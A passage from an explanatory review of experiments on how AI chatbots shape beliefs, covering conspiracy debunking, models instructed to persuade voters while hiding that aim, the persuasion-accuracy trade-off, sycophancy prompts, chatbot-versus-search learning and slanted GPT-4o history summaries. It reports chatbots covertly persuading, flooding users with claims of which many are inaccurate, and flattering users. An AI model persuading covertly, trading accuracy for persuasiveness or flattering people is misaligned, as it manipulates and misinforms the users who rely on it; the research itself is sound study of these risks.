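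(11.0 − 0.70 × 13.4) / 0.30 ≈ 5

The same calculation for the full conversation in Study 2 gives about 14 points for the false theories and 11 for the rest, a much smaller difference. Across the evidence-based versions of both studies, belief in the moon landing hoax fell by about 21 points, but belief rose slightly among 17 people whose theories concerned MKUltra, a real CIA programme of mind-control experiments. It also rose, by 5.6 points, among 14 people who falsely believed that COVID vaccines cause widespread serious harm. These groups are very small, and the effect did not differ significantly between topics in Study 2, where a control group allowed a proper comparison.

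People may have kept their belief in MKUltra because they recognised that the case against it was weak. But people who simply followed the model might have kept it too, since a model trained on information that MKUltra happened would have produced few arguments against it.

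## Political persuasion by models built to persuade

In the debunking experiments, people responded to evidence, and the model's evidence was mostly accurate. A political campaign that builds a chatbot has less reason to care about accuracy, because its goal is to persuade. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested what makes a model more persuasive and how accurate a more persuasive model's claims are.

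Across three experiments, 42,357 adults in the UK gave 76,977 sets of responses. Participants first rated a political position from 0 to 100, such as cutting the country's carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. They then talked with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of the position without revealing that aim. After an average of seven turns and nine minutes, they rated the position again. A control group chatted with a model about a nonpolitical topic, such as cats or dogs. The persuasive effect, measured as the difference between the two groups' final ratings, averaged 9.4 points.

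The 707 positions were politically balanced, so the models argued for the left about as often as for the right. The average effect is therefore close to an average pull. The positions had no answer key, so the researchers couldn't measure truth discrimination, but they could check the factual claims the models made in support.

### Four ways to make a model more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied four things:

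- Scale: they compared models whose initial training had used very different amounts of computing power, across more than four orders of magnitude.
- Training for persuasion: they fine-tuned open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. Separately, they trained a "reward model" on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. The chatbot then drafted 12 or 20 replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted score.
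- Prompting: they told the model to use one of several strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the user's moral values or presenting facts and evidence. A basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as possible.
- Personalisation: they gave some models the participant's initial rating and reasons, and in later experiments also details such as age and party.

Personalisation, which many people had worried about most, added only 0.4 points. The prompt that asked for facts and evidence had the largest effect, 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Appealing to moral values was less persuasive than the basic prompt, and so was "deep canvassing", in which the model first draws out the user's views at length.

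Larger models were more persuasive among the open models that the researchers had trained in the same way, but size made no reliable difference among commercial models. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equally large, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from using 100 times as much computing power. The reward model added 2.3 points to the open models, enough to make a small one about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, but only 0.6 points to the commercial ones.

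### Counting the claims and checking them

The researchers define information density as the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 such claims from more than 91,000 conversations, and a version of it with web search to rate each claim's accuracy on a 100-point scale like the one in the conspiracy experiments. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% did.

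To validate the procedure, two professional fact-checkers reviewed 198 messages. Their average counts correlated with the AI's at 0.87, and their accuracy scores at 0.84. But all the messages came from the older version of GPT-4o, so we know less about how well the procedure works on the newer models, which scored worse. GPT-4.5 scored 70% in the second experiment and 81% in the third, so comparisons of models across experiments may be unreliable.

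Prompts that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, and each additional claim corresponded to about 0.3 more points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, though its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Across all the conditions, the researchers estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effects. The pattern held when they replaced GPT-4o's claim counts with participants' ratings of how much they had learned, so it does not depend on how GPT-4o counts claims.

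### More persuasion, less accuracy

Several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o (March 2025) instead of older (August 2024) | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Reward model, open models | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence | +2.3 points on average | −10 to −16 points in the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 |
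| Ten times the computing power, uniformly trained open models | +1.8 points | +5.0 points |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open models | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |

The last two rows show that the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is not inevitable. Larger open models were both more persuasive and more accurate, and fine-tuning made claims more accurate without making the model less persuasive.

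The trade-off was clearest when the researchers combined all the methods that had increased persuasion. They estimate that the most persuasive combinations moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had initially disagreed. Models in these conditions made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. Across the study, the averages were 5.6 claims and 16%. The most persuasive models therefore made about 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones per conversation, compared with about 5 and 1 across the study.

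Selecting for persuasion can make a model less accurate even if nothing in the process favours falsehoods. Suppose a model drafts two replies, one with four true claims and one with eight claims, of which six are true. If every claim, true or false, adds 0.3 points of persuasion, the first reply scores 1.2 points and the second 2.4. A reward model would select the second, and the share of accurate claims would drop from 100% to 75%. A model arguing for the opposite position would also become more persuasive this way.

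This kind of selection raises average pull but gives people worse evidence to judge by. The worse evidence matters most for people like Ben in the moon landing example, who accept any evidence that sounds plausible. A false claim can support a sound conclusion, so the drop in accuracy does not show that people formed worse opinions about policy.

### Did the inaccurate claims do the persuading?

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the inaccurate claims might have caused the extra persuasion or merely accompanied it. They lean toward the second explanation, based on two analyses.

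The first test compared the usual information prompt with one that told Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, to make up information. The model's persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or half an additional inaccurate claim in a conversation with 20 claims, so the test could hardly have detected an effect of inaccuracy. It shows mainly that telling this model to make up information did not make it more persuasive.

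The second analysis predicted each condition's persuasive effect from its total number of claims and its number of inaccurate ones. The coefficient on total claims is the predicted gain in persuasion from one more accurate claim. Adding the coefficient on inaccurate claims gives the predicted gain from one more inaccurate claim, which in the third experiment is 0.31 − 0.30 = 0.01 points.

| Data | One more accurate claim | One more inaccurate claim |
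|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, first conversation | +1.21 points | −2.24 points |
| Experiment 1, second conversation | +0.43 points | +0.23 points |
| Experiment 2 | +0.49 points | +0.14 points |
| Experiment 3 | +0.31 points | +0.01 points |

In no row of the table are inaccurate claims associated with more persuasion than accurate ones. But the difference was statistically significant only in the first and last rows, and the researchers did not assign accuracy at random. The first row includes very small models that made many mistakes and may have been poor persuaders for other reasons, such as clumsy writing. The table therefore suggests only tentatively that people gave inaccurate claims little weight, which would mean they could tell true claims from false ones.

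Later evidence suggests that people can barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that both kinds of claim had about the same association with persuasion. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up also had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effects, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. If people had ignored the inaccurate claims, the number of accurate claims should have explained more of the variation than the total did.

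Neither study found evidence that falsehoods persuade better than facts. David Rand, who worked on the 2025 study, offers a simpler explanation in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. He says a model that needs many facts will "run out of good ones" and use worse ones.

Whether inaccuracy contributes to persuasion depends on what would replace it. A model that replaced each false claim with a true one would probably persuade people about as well, but one that left the false claims out would have fewer claims to make and would probably persuade them less. This may partly explain why GPT-4o made a weaker case for conspiracy theories when it had to be accurate, since true claims that support them are harder to find.

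### Is it the number of claims?

The argument about running out of good facts depends on people responding to the number of claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested whether they do more directly, by slowing a model down. AI models argued about British policy against human persuaders, including debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. Even after the debaters had practised against the AI, it moved people 4.1 points further than they did.

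The researchers then limited some of the models to human speed and length. The average number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and the advantage over the debaters disappeared. Participants' ratings of the model's arguments and of how much they had learned dropped by about 12 points, nearly twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them. This supports the explanation that the models persuade by making more claims, but the limit also left the model fewer words for anything else and gave people more time between messages to think of objections.

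Other newer models fit the pattern less well. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave seven models either the same information prompt or a plain instruction to persuade, in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. Overall, the information prompt was no more persuasive than the plain instruction. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased the share of people taking its side by 20 percentage points with the information prompt, up from 17 with the plain instruction, while GPT-5's effect fell from 20 points to 11.

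Chen and colleagues also had an AI rate the strategies used in each conversation. Citing sources and numbers had no clear association with attitude change, while urging the user to take a concrete action had the strongest. Attitude change may partly explain the urging, because a model is more likely to suggest signing a petition to someone it has already persuaded.

One possible reason for the prompt's weaker effect is that newer models offer plenty of facts anyway. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a newer model made 2.0 claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the 2025 study, using the same persuasion prompt and some of the same issues. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the older one is an average that includes small models and other strategies.

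### Arguing for a presidential candidate

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published a companion study of voters in *Nature* on the same day as the *Science* study. In its main experiment, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model before the 2024 presidential election (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The model argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump and was told to be respectful and stick to the facts. Participants knew that it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia, whereas the models in the *Science* study were told to hide that aim.

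Support for the model's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. Conversations about policy worked better than conversations about personality. The effect was larger among people who had opposed the candidate, although accounts of the study disagree about which voters moved by almost 4 points. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris, and an AFP story in The Star, *Studies* (2025), also gives almost four points for Trump supporters. Science News reports shifts of almost 4 and about 2.3 points but attributes the larger one to Harris voters. Either way, the two groups moved by about 3 points on average.

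The effects were much larger in similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, where people who opposed the model's candidate moved by about 10 points. Effects also reached double digits in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Americans may have been harder to move on Trump and Harris because they already knew so much about them. In the main experiment, the shifts were seldom large enough to change how someone planned to vote.

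The researchers analysed 27 strategies in the conversations and found that supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success. When they forbade the model to use facts and evidence, it became less persuasive. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make a model perform worse in general, so the missing facts may not be the reason it persuaded less. The no-facts version of the debunking conversations had a similar problem.

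Most of the models' claims were accurate, but models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. This difference held across countries and models, and politically balanced groups of laypeople confirmed it. Vargiu and Nai suggest that it reflects imbalances in the models' knowledge.

If voters could tell good evidence from bad, this difference should have made the right-leaning models less persuasive. The size of the shifts can't show whether it did, because the opponents who heard the case for Trump were Harris voters, those who heard the case for Harris were Trump voters, and one group may have been easier to persuade. A fairer test would randomly assign undecided voters to hear one side or the other and keep the number of claims equal.

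### What a model can do and what it does by default

All of these models had instructions to change people's minds, so the experiments measure how far a model can move people toward a position that someone else chose. An ordinary chatbot might set out both sides of a political question, make fewer claims, or stop after one message. Participants were also paid, and someone with an ordinary question might not spend nine minutes discussing it.

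When researchers assign models to argue opposite sides, the models' effects on public opinion largely cancel out. A model's default answer instead pushes everyone who asks the question in the same direction, so even a small average effect could shift opinion across a population. Measuring that effect requires experiments in which the model answers as it normally would.

A change in ratings may fade, and it may not predict a change in behaviour. In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, the AI's average effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), prompting a model to give information about an issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective way to change behaviour, such as signing a petition.

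Still, the two versions of GPT-4o show that a model can become more persuasive and less accurate without special training by a campaign. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used both versions as OpenAI had released them, and attribute the difference to changes in the company's training. OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders can't tell which change was responsible. We also don't know whether the newer version's ordinary answers changed people's views more, because the researchers tested it only with instructions to persuade.

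## Chatbots compared with web search, on facts and on opinions

Voters who ask a chatbot about immigration usually want information, and the chatbot usually has no instructions to take a side. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of use in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*. They surveyed 2,499 British adults around the general election of July 2024 and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot about political issues or current affairs. They then ran randomised trials with 2,858 other people. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

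### What people learned

In the first trial, 1,147 people rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each topic had eight true statements (for example, that the UK's ten warmest years on record have all come since 2002) and eight false ones (for example, that there is documented evidence of 5G networks spreading COVID-19). Participants then researched two randomly chosen topics and rated the statements again. A random 584 of them used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral), and the other 563 used a search engine.

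The two topics that a person did not research serve as controls. People may change a rating because they are tired or have had longer to think about the statement, but this should happen on all four topics, so a larger change on the researched topics must come from the research. The controls may not be perfect, because someone who discovers that they were wrong about immigration may also become more cautious about crime statistics, which would make research look less effective than it was.

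The researchers measured learning by how much the gap between ratings of true and false statements widened. Suppose agreement with true statements on the researched topics rises by 0.3 points and agreement with false ones falls by 0.2, so the gap widens by 0.5. If the gap also widens by 0.1 on the unresearched topics, research accounts for the remaining 0.4. Statisticians call this difference a three-way interaction between time, truth and research.

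Luettgau and colleagues estimate the interaction at 0.26 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.32), which means people learned a little from their research. The estimate comes from a model for ordered ratings, so it is in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that a person gives a rating above a certain level) rather than points on the seven-point scale. If those odds were even before the research and the effect were split equally between true and false statements, the chance of a rating above that level would rise from 50% to about 53% for a true statement and fall to about 47% for a false one.

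The chatbot and search groups differed by only 0.02. Average ratings changed somewhat more in the chatbot group (up 0.13 points on true statements and down 0.18 on false ones) than in the search group (up 0.08 and down 0.10), but the model, which also uses the unresearched topics, shows almost no difference. Chatbot users finished in 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for search users.

The experiment does not show that people learned equally from chatbots and web search, although the researchers conclude that they did. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference of up to 0.05 in either direction as negligible. To show equivalence, the whole interval around their estimate would have to fall within that range, but it runs from −0.09 to 0.13. The chatbots' effect could have been smaller than that of search by about a third of the average effect, or larger by half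 of it.

The answer key also has some errors. It marks as true the statement that renewables already provide 50% of UK energy, but they provide about half of the country's electricity and a much smaller share of its energy. It marks as false the statement that some scientists have claimed lockdowns had little effect on death rates, although some have. A participant who learned the facts about these statements would have scored worse. Both groups rated the same statements, so the errors shouldn't favour either source, but they could make both seem less informative and hide a difference between them.

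Taylor and Richey found something similar in *AI chatbots and political learning*, where they gave Americans ChatGPT, Google or no help with questions about crime rates and vaccine safety. People with ChatGPT learned more than those with no help and about as much as those with Google, and they understood what they had read somewhat better than the Google users did. A quiz may not measure other differences, though. In a study described in Science News' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, web search led to deeper knowledge than chatbot summaries.

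The effect of 0.26 compares true and false statements, but it does not measure truth discrimination because the researchers never had a chatbot argue for the false ones. The comparison with search also can't show whether people weighed the evidence, since someone can accept the first search result as readily as a chatbot's answer. It does show that, on these topics, people who relied on a chatbot's default answers did not end up noticeably worse informed than people who chose their own sources.

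Search engines and chatbots differ in both the information they give and the form they give it in, so either could explain a difference in their effects. *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, kept the information the same by giving 1,463 Californians either the state's official voter guide for the November 2024 ballot or a chatbot that drew its answers from that guide. The chatbot's users were 18% more accurate on questions that required reading further into the guide, and about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. A week later, without either source, the two groups scored the same. The chatbot had no clear effect on which way people voted, although the estimates were imprecise. It could still have introduced a slant through what it selected from the guide, but the experiment found no sign of a large one.

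### Instructions to flatter or persuade

Luettgau and colleagues' second trial included 1,711 people and tested whether changing GPT-4o's instructions would change what people learned from it. One version received the participant's own opinions on the topic and instructions to be "as sycophantic as possible", treat the participant as an expert and write what they wanted to hear. Another received five opinions, drawn at random from either the progressive or the conservative side, and instructions to persuade the participant of them using only true information. A third had no special instructions.

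Neither instruction detectably changed how much people learned (estimated effect 0.03, interval −0.06 to 0.12). This seems hard to reconcile with the political persuasion experiments, in which a conversation moved people's views by an average of 9.4 points out of 100. Kobi Hackenburg worked on both, so a difference between laboratories can't explain the discrepancy.

One likely reason is that the participants chose the questions. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the conversation was about the position the model had to defend. Here, participants came with something to look up, and the model had to make its case while answering their questions. Someone who asks how many migrants arrived in 2023 gives the model little opportunity to argue that immigration should fall. Chatbot users seem especially likely to ask such narrow questions. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), ChatGPT users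 described starting with a narrow or specific query in 33% of their entries, compared with 4% for Google users.

The other reason is that the researchers told the model to argue for opinions, such as that prison sentences should be harsher, but tested learning with factual statements, such as that nearly 1,000 knife offences take place in the UK every week. A model could follow its instructions and still give the right number. The model also had to keep to true information, a requirement that made GPT-4o much less persuasive when it argued for conspiracy theories.

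The trial therefore shows that these instructions did little harm to people's knowledge. It gives weaker evidence about their opinions, which participants also rated, because any pull toward the randomly assigned sides would cancel out in the average. Detecting that pull would require comparing people given opposite sides, but the published model compares only the persuasive version with the ordinary one. Flattery could also cancel out, by making progressives more progressive and conservatives more conservative.

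The researchers also measured "extremism", but their measure would have missed much of this because it counted only ratings that crossed from one side of the scale to the other. It would not have counted someone who moved from mild to complete agreement.

### Flattery and convergence

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested flattery in a way that avoids this problem. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, choosing investments or dividing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they leaned. They then decided either alone or after discussing the decision for about three minutes with an AI, which either imitated an ordinary chatbot or was told to help them feel confident in their leaning. The researchers could then check whether people who leaned opposite ways moved further apart or closer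 together.

The ordinary version was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet talking with it brought people who leaned opposite ways closer together. Without a chat, their choices differed by about 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, and each side moved roughly the same distance. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the experiment, 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further apart.

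In the more sycophantic version, 77% of considerations supported the participant's leaning, and the narrowing almost disappeared (0.03, not significantly different from zero). Sycophancy therefore cancelled the narrowing that an ordinary conversation would have caused, but it did not push people further apart than if they had decided alone.

When people who start on opposite sides move toward each other, they might be converging on a default or all getting closer to the right answer. The tasks with correct answers offer some evidence for the second explanation, because the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. In the other tasks, Conlon and Schwardmann could measure only how certain people were that they had made the best decision for themselves. Certainty rose by 0.12 standard deviations, which they interpret as a sign that people found the advice informative.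 But Liu and colleagues' quiz takers also became more confident after talking to Claude, while their accuracy fell slightly. For a choice such as how much to give a stranger, Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment can't show whether the chatbot reminded people of something they cared about or drew them toward a moderate answer.

Flattery may do more damage in tasks where people need to look for mistakes to make progress. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested sycophantic feedback on 557 people who were trying to discover a hidden rule. In such tasks, people often check only examples that fit their first guess, when they need one that contradicts it. Conlon and Schwardmann cite this experiment as evidence that AI can strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information in favour of existing beliefs.

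### Both sources moved opinions the same way

In Luettgau and colleagues' first trial, participants also rated ten opinions on each topic, five progressive and five conservative. Agreement with the progressive opinions, relative to the conservative ones, rose by 0.23 log-odds more on topics participants had researched than on topics they had not (95% interval 0.13 to 0.33). On the same scale, research shifted their opinions almost as much as it improved their knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute's public summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, reports the improvement in knowledge but not the shift in opinion.

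The shift was about the same for both sources, with a difference of 0.02 and an interval from −0.12 to 0.16. That counts against the idea that chatbots were pulling people toward a progressive default that they would not have met elsewhere. But it leaves several explanations for the shift itself:

- Informed opinion: the facts may have given people reasons to change their minds. Someone who learns that keeping an offender in prison costs about as much as sending a pupil to Eton, an expensive private school, might become less keen on longer sentences.
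- A shared slant: chatbots learn from text that includes much of the web, so they may lean the same way as the pages that a search engine finds. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) describes an audit in which automated accounts put neutral queries to four search engines shortly before the 2024 European elections, alongside a similar check of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Bias in both kinds of source would explain the shift only if it ran in the same direction.
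- Unbalanced statements: there were equal numbers of progressive and conservative opinions, but the evidence may have borne on them unequally. One conservative statement was that high immigration makes it harder for native-born people to find work. This is mostly a factual claim, and a person who found evidence against it could reject it without changing any of their values.
- Unbalanced participants: more than twice as many had voted Labour (32%) as Conservative (13%). If people look for support for what they already think, a group that leans left will on average move further left, whichever source it uses.

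All four explanations predict an equal shift with chatbots and with search, which is what the researchers found. The comparison with topics that participants did not research shows that research caused the shift, but not whether the research was balanced. More than one of the explanations may be true.

Splitting the existing data by participants' politics and by type of statement could narrow down the explanations for the average shift. If conservatives had become more conservative and progressives more progressive, the mix of participants would explain the shift. If only answers to the partly factual statements had changed, people might have changed their beliefs about the world and kept their values. Telling informed opinion from a shared slant is harder because it would require material that people on both sides accepted as fair.

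Among chatbot users in the survey who thought a chatbot's answers on politics had influenced them in a liberal or conservative direction, 63% said the direction was liberal. These are self-reports, and even accurate ones wouldn't show whether the users had followed the evidence or the chatbot's slant.

### Facts and opinions in one experiment

Luettgau and colleagues' participants chose what to ask, so they did not all receive the same answers. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) used a less realistic but more controlled design in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*. They showed 304 Americans short AI responses written in advance, 12 on factual claims and 12 on opinions from a Reddit debating forum. Participants rated each claim from 0 to 100 before and after reading the response, and could not choose 50, so they had to take a side.

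The AI always gave the correct answer on factual claims, though participants did not know this. On opinions, it supported the participant's view half the time and opposed it the other half.

| | Factual claims | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| On the AI's side before reading | 63.3% | 50.0% |
| On the AI's side after reading | 80.0% | 65.2% |
| Average move toward the AI's side | 15.4 points | 10.9 points |
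| Influence that participants reported (0 to 100) | 66.6 | 54.5 |

Agreement with the AI rose by about the same amount in both tasks, 16.7 percentage points on facts and 15.2 on opinions. But people already agreed with the AI more often on facts, so the net gain was a larger share of the initial disagreements, 46% compared with 30% on opinions. People also became surer of their beliefs on factual claims, with more ratings near 0 or 100 afterwards, and this change was weaker on opinions.

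Across both tasks, participants switched to the AI's side in 21.0% of all responses. They had initially disagreed with it in about 43%, so uptake was roughly 48%. Agreement with the AI rose by less than the number of switches, so people must also have left the AI's side in about 5% of responses, or roughly one in eleven of those where they had initially agreed with it. Some of the switches toward the AI were probably also second thoughts that people would have had without its influence.

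Counting only how often people switched sides would miss two other changes. In 28.7% of responses, people already agreed with the AI and became more certain. In another 9.0%, they disagreed with it and became less certain without switching sides.

Because the AI supported and opposed people's opinions equally often, the 10.9 points in the opinion task are a reasonable estimate of average pull. The 15.4 points on factual claims could combine average pull with a response to good evidence. The experiment can't separate the two because the AI never gave a wrong answer, so the experiment measured the uptake of true answers (T) but not of false ones (F). Wu and colleagues also excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right. Because the AI was always correct, this may have removed a few people who resisted it.

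People moved further on facts than on opinions, but the two tasks differed in other ways besides whether they had correct answers. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy on the factual claims but none for their opinions. The researchers also chose factual claims that were not common knowledge, whereas participants may well have already thought about the opinion topics. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a much wider range of tasks and found no significant difference between tasks with and without correct answers in how much the chatbot brought people's answers closer together.

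### Detail, tone and misreading

Wu and colleagues also varied how detailed and how confident the AI's responses were. Some responses had one source and one key fact, while others had at least two of each and more statistics. Each came in hedged ("I'm not sure"), confident ("undoubtedly") and neutral versions. More detailed responses moved people further and made them more likely to switch, which fits the finding that models persuade partly by supplying more claims.

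The neutral tone moved people most, by 15.6 points on average, compared with 13.2 for the confident tone and 10.6 for the hedged one. Liu and colleagues had linked words such as "absolutely" to part of Claude's lead over human persuaders. In this experiment, which varied the wording at random, adding such phrases to a neutral answer did not make it more persuasive. The researchers also note that the model wrote without hedges unless they asked for them, so its default tone was close to the most persuasive of the three, whether or not it had good reason to be sure.

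Participants also had to identify which side the AI had taken, and 9.8% of their responses were wrong. Mistakes were about as common on facts as on opinions, and more common among people who had been unsure to begin with. Neither the amount of detail nor the tone made a clear difference.

Misreadings help explain why people moved away from the AI's side in 19.3% of responses. Some of this movement was probably noise, since even a one-point shift on the slider counted. But people moved away in 75% of the responses they had misread, compared with 13% of the others, so misreadings account for more than a third of these cases. Many of these people were apparently trying to follow the AI. When Wu and colleagues classified responses by the side participants thought the AI had taken, movement away from it fell to 12.2%, and switches to its side rose from 21.0% to 23.6%. A measure based on what the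 AI wrote may therefore understate how willing people were to follow it.

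## History summaries with a default or an assigned slant

Most of the experiments so far either told a model which side to take or let it answer as it normally would. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) did both in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. One group read GPT-4o's ordinary account of a historical event, two read versions that the researchers had slanted to the left or right, and a fourth read Wikipedia. This rare design makes it possible to compare how much the default and the assigned slants shift readers' opinions.

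### Four accounts of two protests

The 1,912 participants resembled the US population in age, education, political ideology and several other respects. They read about the Seattle General Strike, in which 65,000 workers stopped work from 6 to 11 February 1919, and the Third World Liberation Front protests of 1968, in which student groups campaigned for courses on the histories and cultures of ethnic minorities. Many universities later set up ethnic studies departments.

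For the default version, the researchers told GPT-4o to act as a historian and teacher and asked for a summary. For the slanted versions, they first gave it survey questions about political issues with liberal or conservative answers, so that it would write from that point of view. Each participant read about both events from the same randomly chosen source.

After each text, participants gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

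| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 |

All three differences were statistically significant, and the results were similar for each event. Compared with Wikipedia, the default summaries had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones, although nobody had asked GPT-4o for a slant.

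The assigned slants moved readers by about 0.16 points on average. Readers of the default summaries differed from readers of Wikipedia by 0.10 points, which is what we would see if one reader in ten moved a whole step to the left and the rest did not move. On a 100-point scale, these effects would be about 4 points and 2.5 points. The models built for political persuasion moved people more than twice as far, but they argued directly for the position that participants rated.

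### Liberal, moderate and conservative readers

The liberal version moved all three political groups by similar amounts: 0.21 points among liberals, 0.18 among moderates and 0.19 among conservatives. The conservative version moved conservatives 0.17 points to the right but had no significant effect on liberals or moderates. The default version did not differ significantly from Wikipedia in any group.

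This last result could reflect smaller samples. If the groups were about equal in size, an effect within one of them would have to reach roughly 0.16 points to be significant, so an effect of 0.10 would usually go undetected. But Shu and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which can provide evidence that an effect is absent, and found moderate support for no effect in each group. The overall effect is an average over the groups, so it can't be 0.10 if the effect in every group is zero. The published effect size implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 for the overall effect, so the default may have had a small effect on everyone, or an effect smaller than 0.10.

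Conservatives did not resist the liberal version, so resistance to opposing views probably doesn't explain why the conservative version failed to move liberals. The researchers suggest that the conservative instructions may have conflicted with GPT-4o's own leaning and made the text less effective.

### How an accurate summary can pull

All the AI summaries were factually accurate, so any slant had to come from what they included and emphasised. One summary of the Seattle strike might begin with the tens of thousands of workers from different industries who acted together, while another might begin with the fact that the strike ended without success in less than a week. These openings leave different impressions of whether striking is a good idea.

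Suppose there are ten important facts about a strike, five that reflect well on the strikers and five that reflect badly. A summary has room for six, and its author picks four favourable facts and two unfavourable ones. A reader who takes the six as a fair sample will conclude that two thirds of the evidence favours the strikers, when only half does. A reader who knew the author's habits could correct for them, but it is hard to learn those habits from a single summary. This resembles the paltering in the conspiracy experiments, except that the author need not intend to mislead anyone. People may also disagree about which six facts matter most.

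Testing what readers know would not reveal this kind of slant. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) also tested how well participants in the same experiment remembered facts that appeared in every version. Readers of the default AI summaries scored about half a standard deviation higher than readers of Wikipedia, and readers of the slanted versions also scored higher than the Wikipedia readers.

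The researchers suspect that the AI summaries were easier to read, with shorter sentences. Clearer writing can't by itself explain the shift to the left, because the conservative summaries also improved recall but moved opinion to the right. Still, readers who take in more of a text may also absorb more of its slant. The default summaries' leftward shift relative to Wikipedia could therefore come partly from GPT-4o's style and partly from a more liberal choice of facts. Testing an AI rewrite of the Wikipedia article that kept its content and emphasis would help separate the two effects.

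### Wikipedia as a comparison source

A Wikipedia article gives everyone in the comparison group the same text, whereas web searches would lead them to different pages. Karell and colleagues shortened or otherwise lightly edited the articles to match the AI summaries in length. They chose Wikipedia because people use it to learn about history, and they stress that they do not regard it, or any other source, as unbiased.

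The 0.10 points therefore measure only the distance between two texts. Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, cite early evidence that Wikipedia had a modest left-leaning slant, which weakened over time. They compared 17,790 Wikipedia articles with those in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI generates with its Grok model. About a third of the pairs were very similar. In the rest, Grokipedia on average cited news sources further to the right, though the ones it cited most often still leaned mostly left. History was among the subjects with the largest shifts. The same GPT-4o default summary might therefore have looked more liberal next to a Grokipedia article than it did next to Wikipedia's.

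The midpoint between the average opinions of people who read the two assigned slants is about 3.52. Readers of the default summaries averaged 0.05 points to the left of it, and readers of Wikipedia averaged 0.05 points to the right. The midpoint isn't a neutral standard either, since one set of instructions may have produced a stronger slant than the other. The experiment didn't include a group that read nothing about the events. Such a group would have shown whether the default moved people to the left or Wikipedia moved them to the right, but not which opinion was better informed.

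The gap between the liberal and conservative versions does not depend on the comparison source, so the evidence that framing influences opinion is stronger than the evidence that GPT-4o's default is biased.

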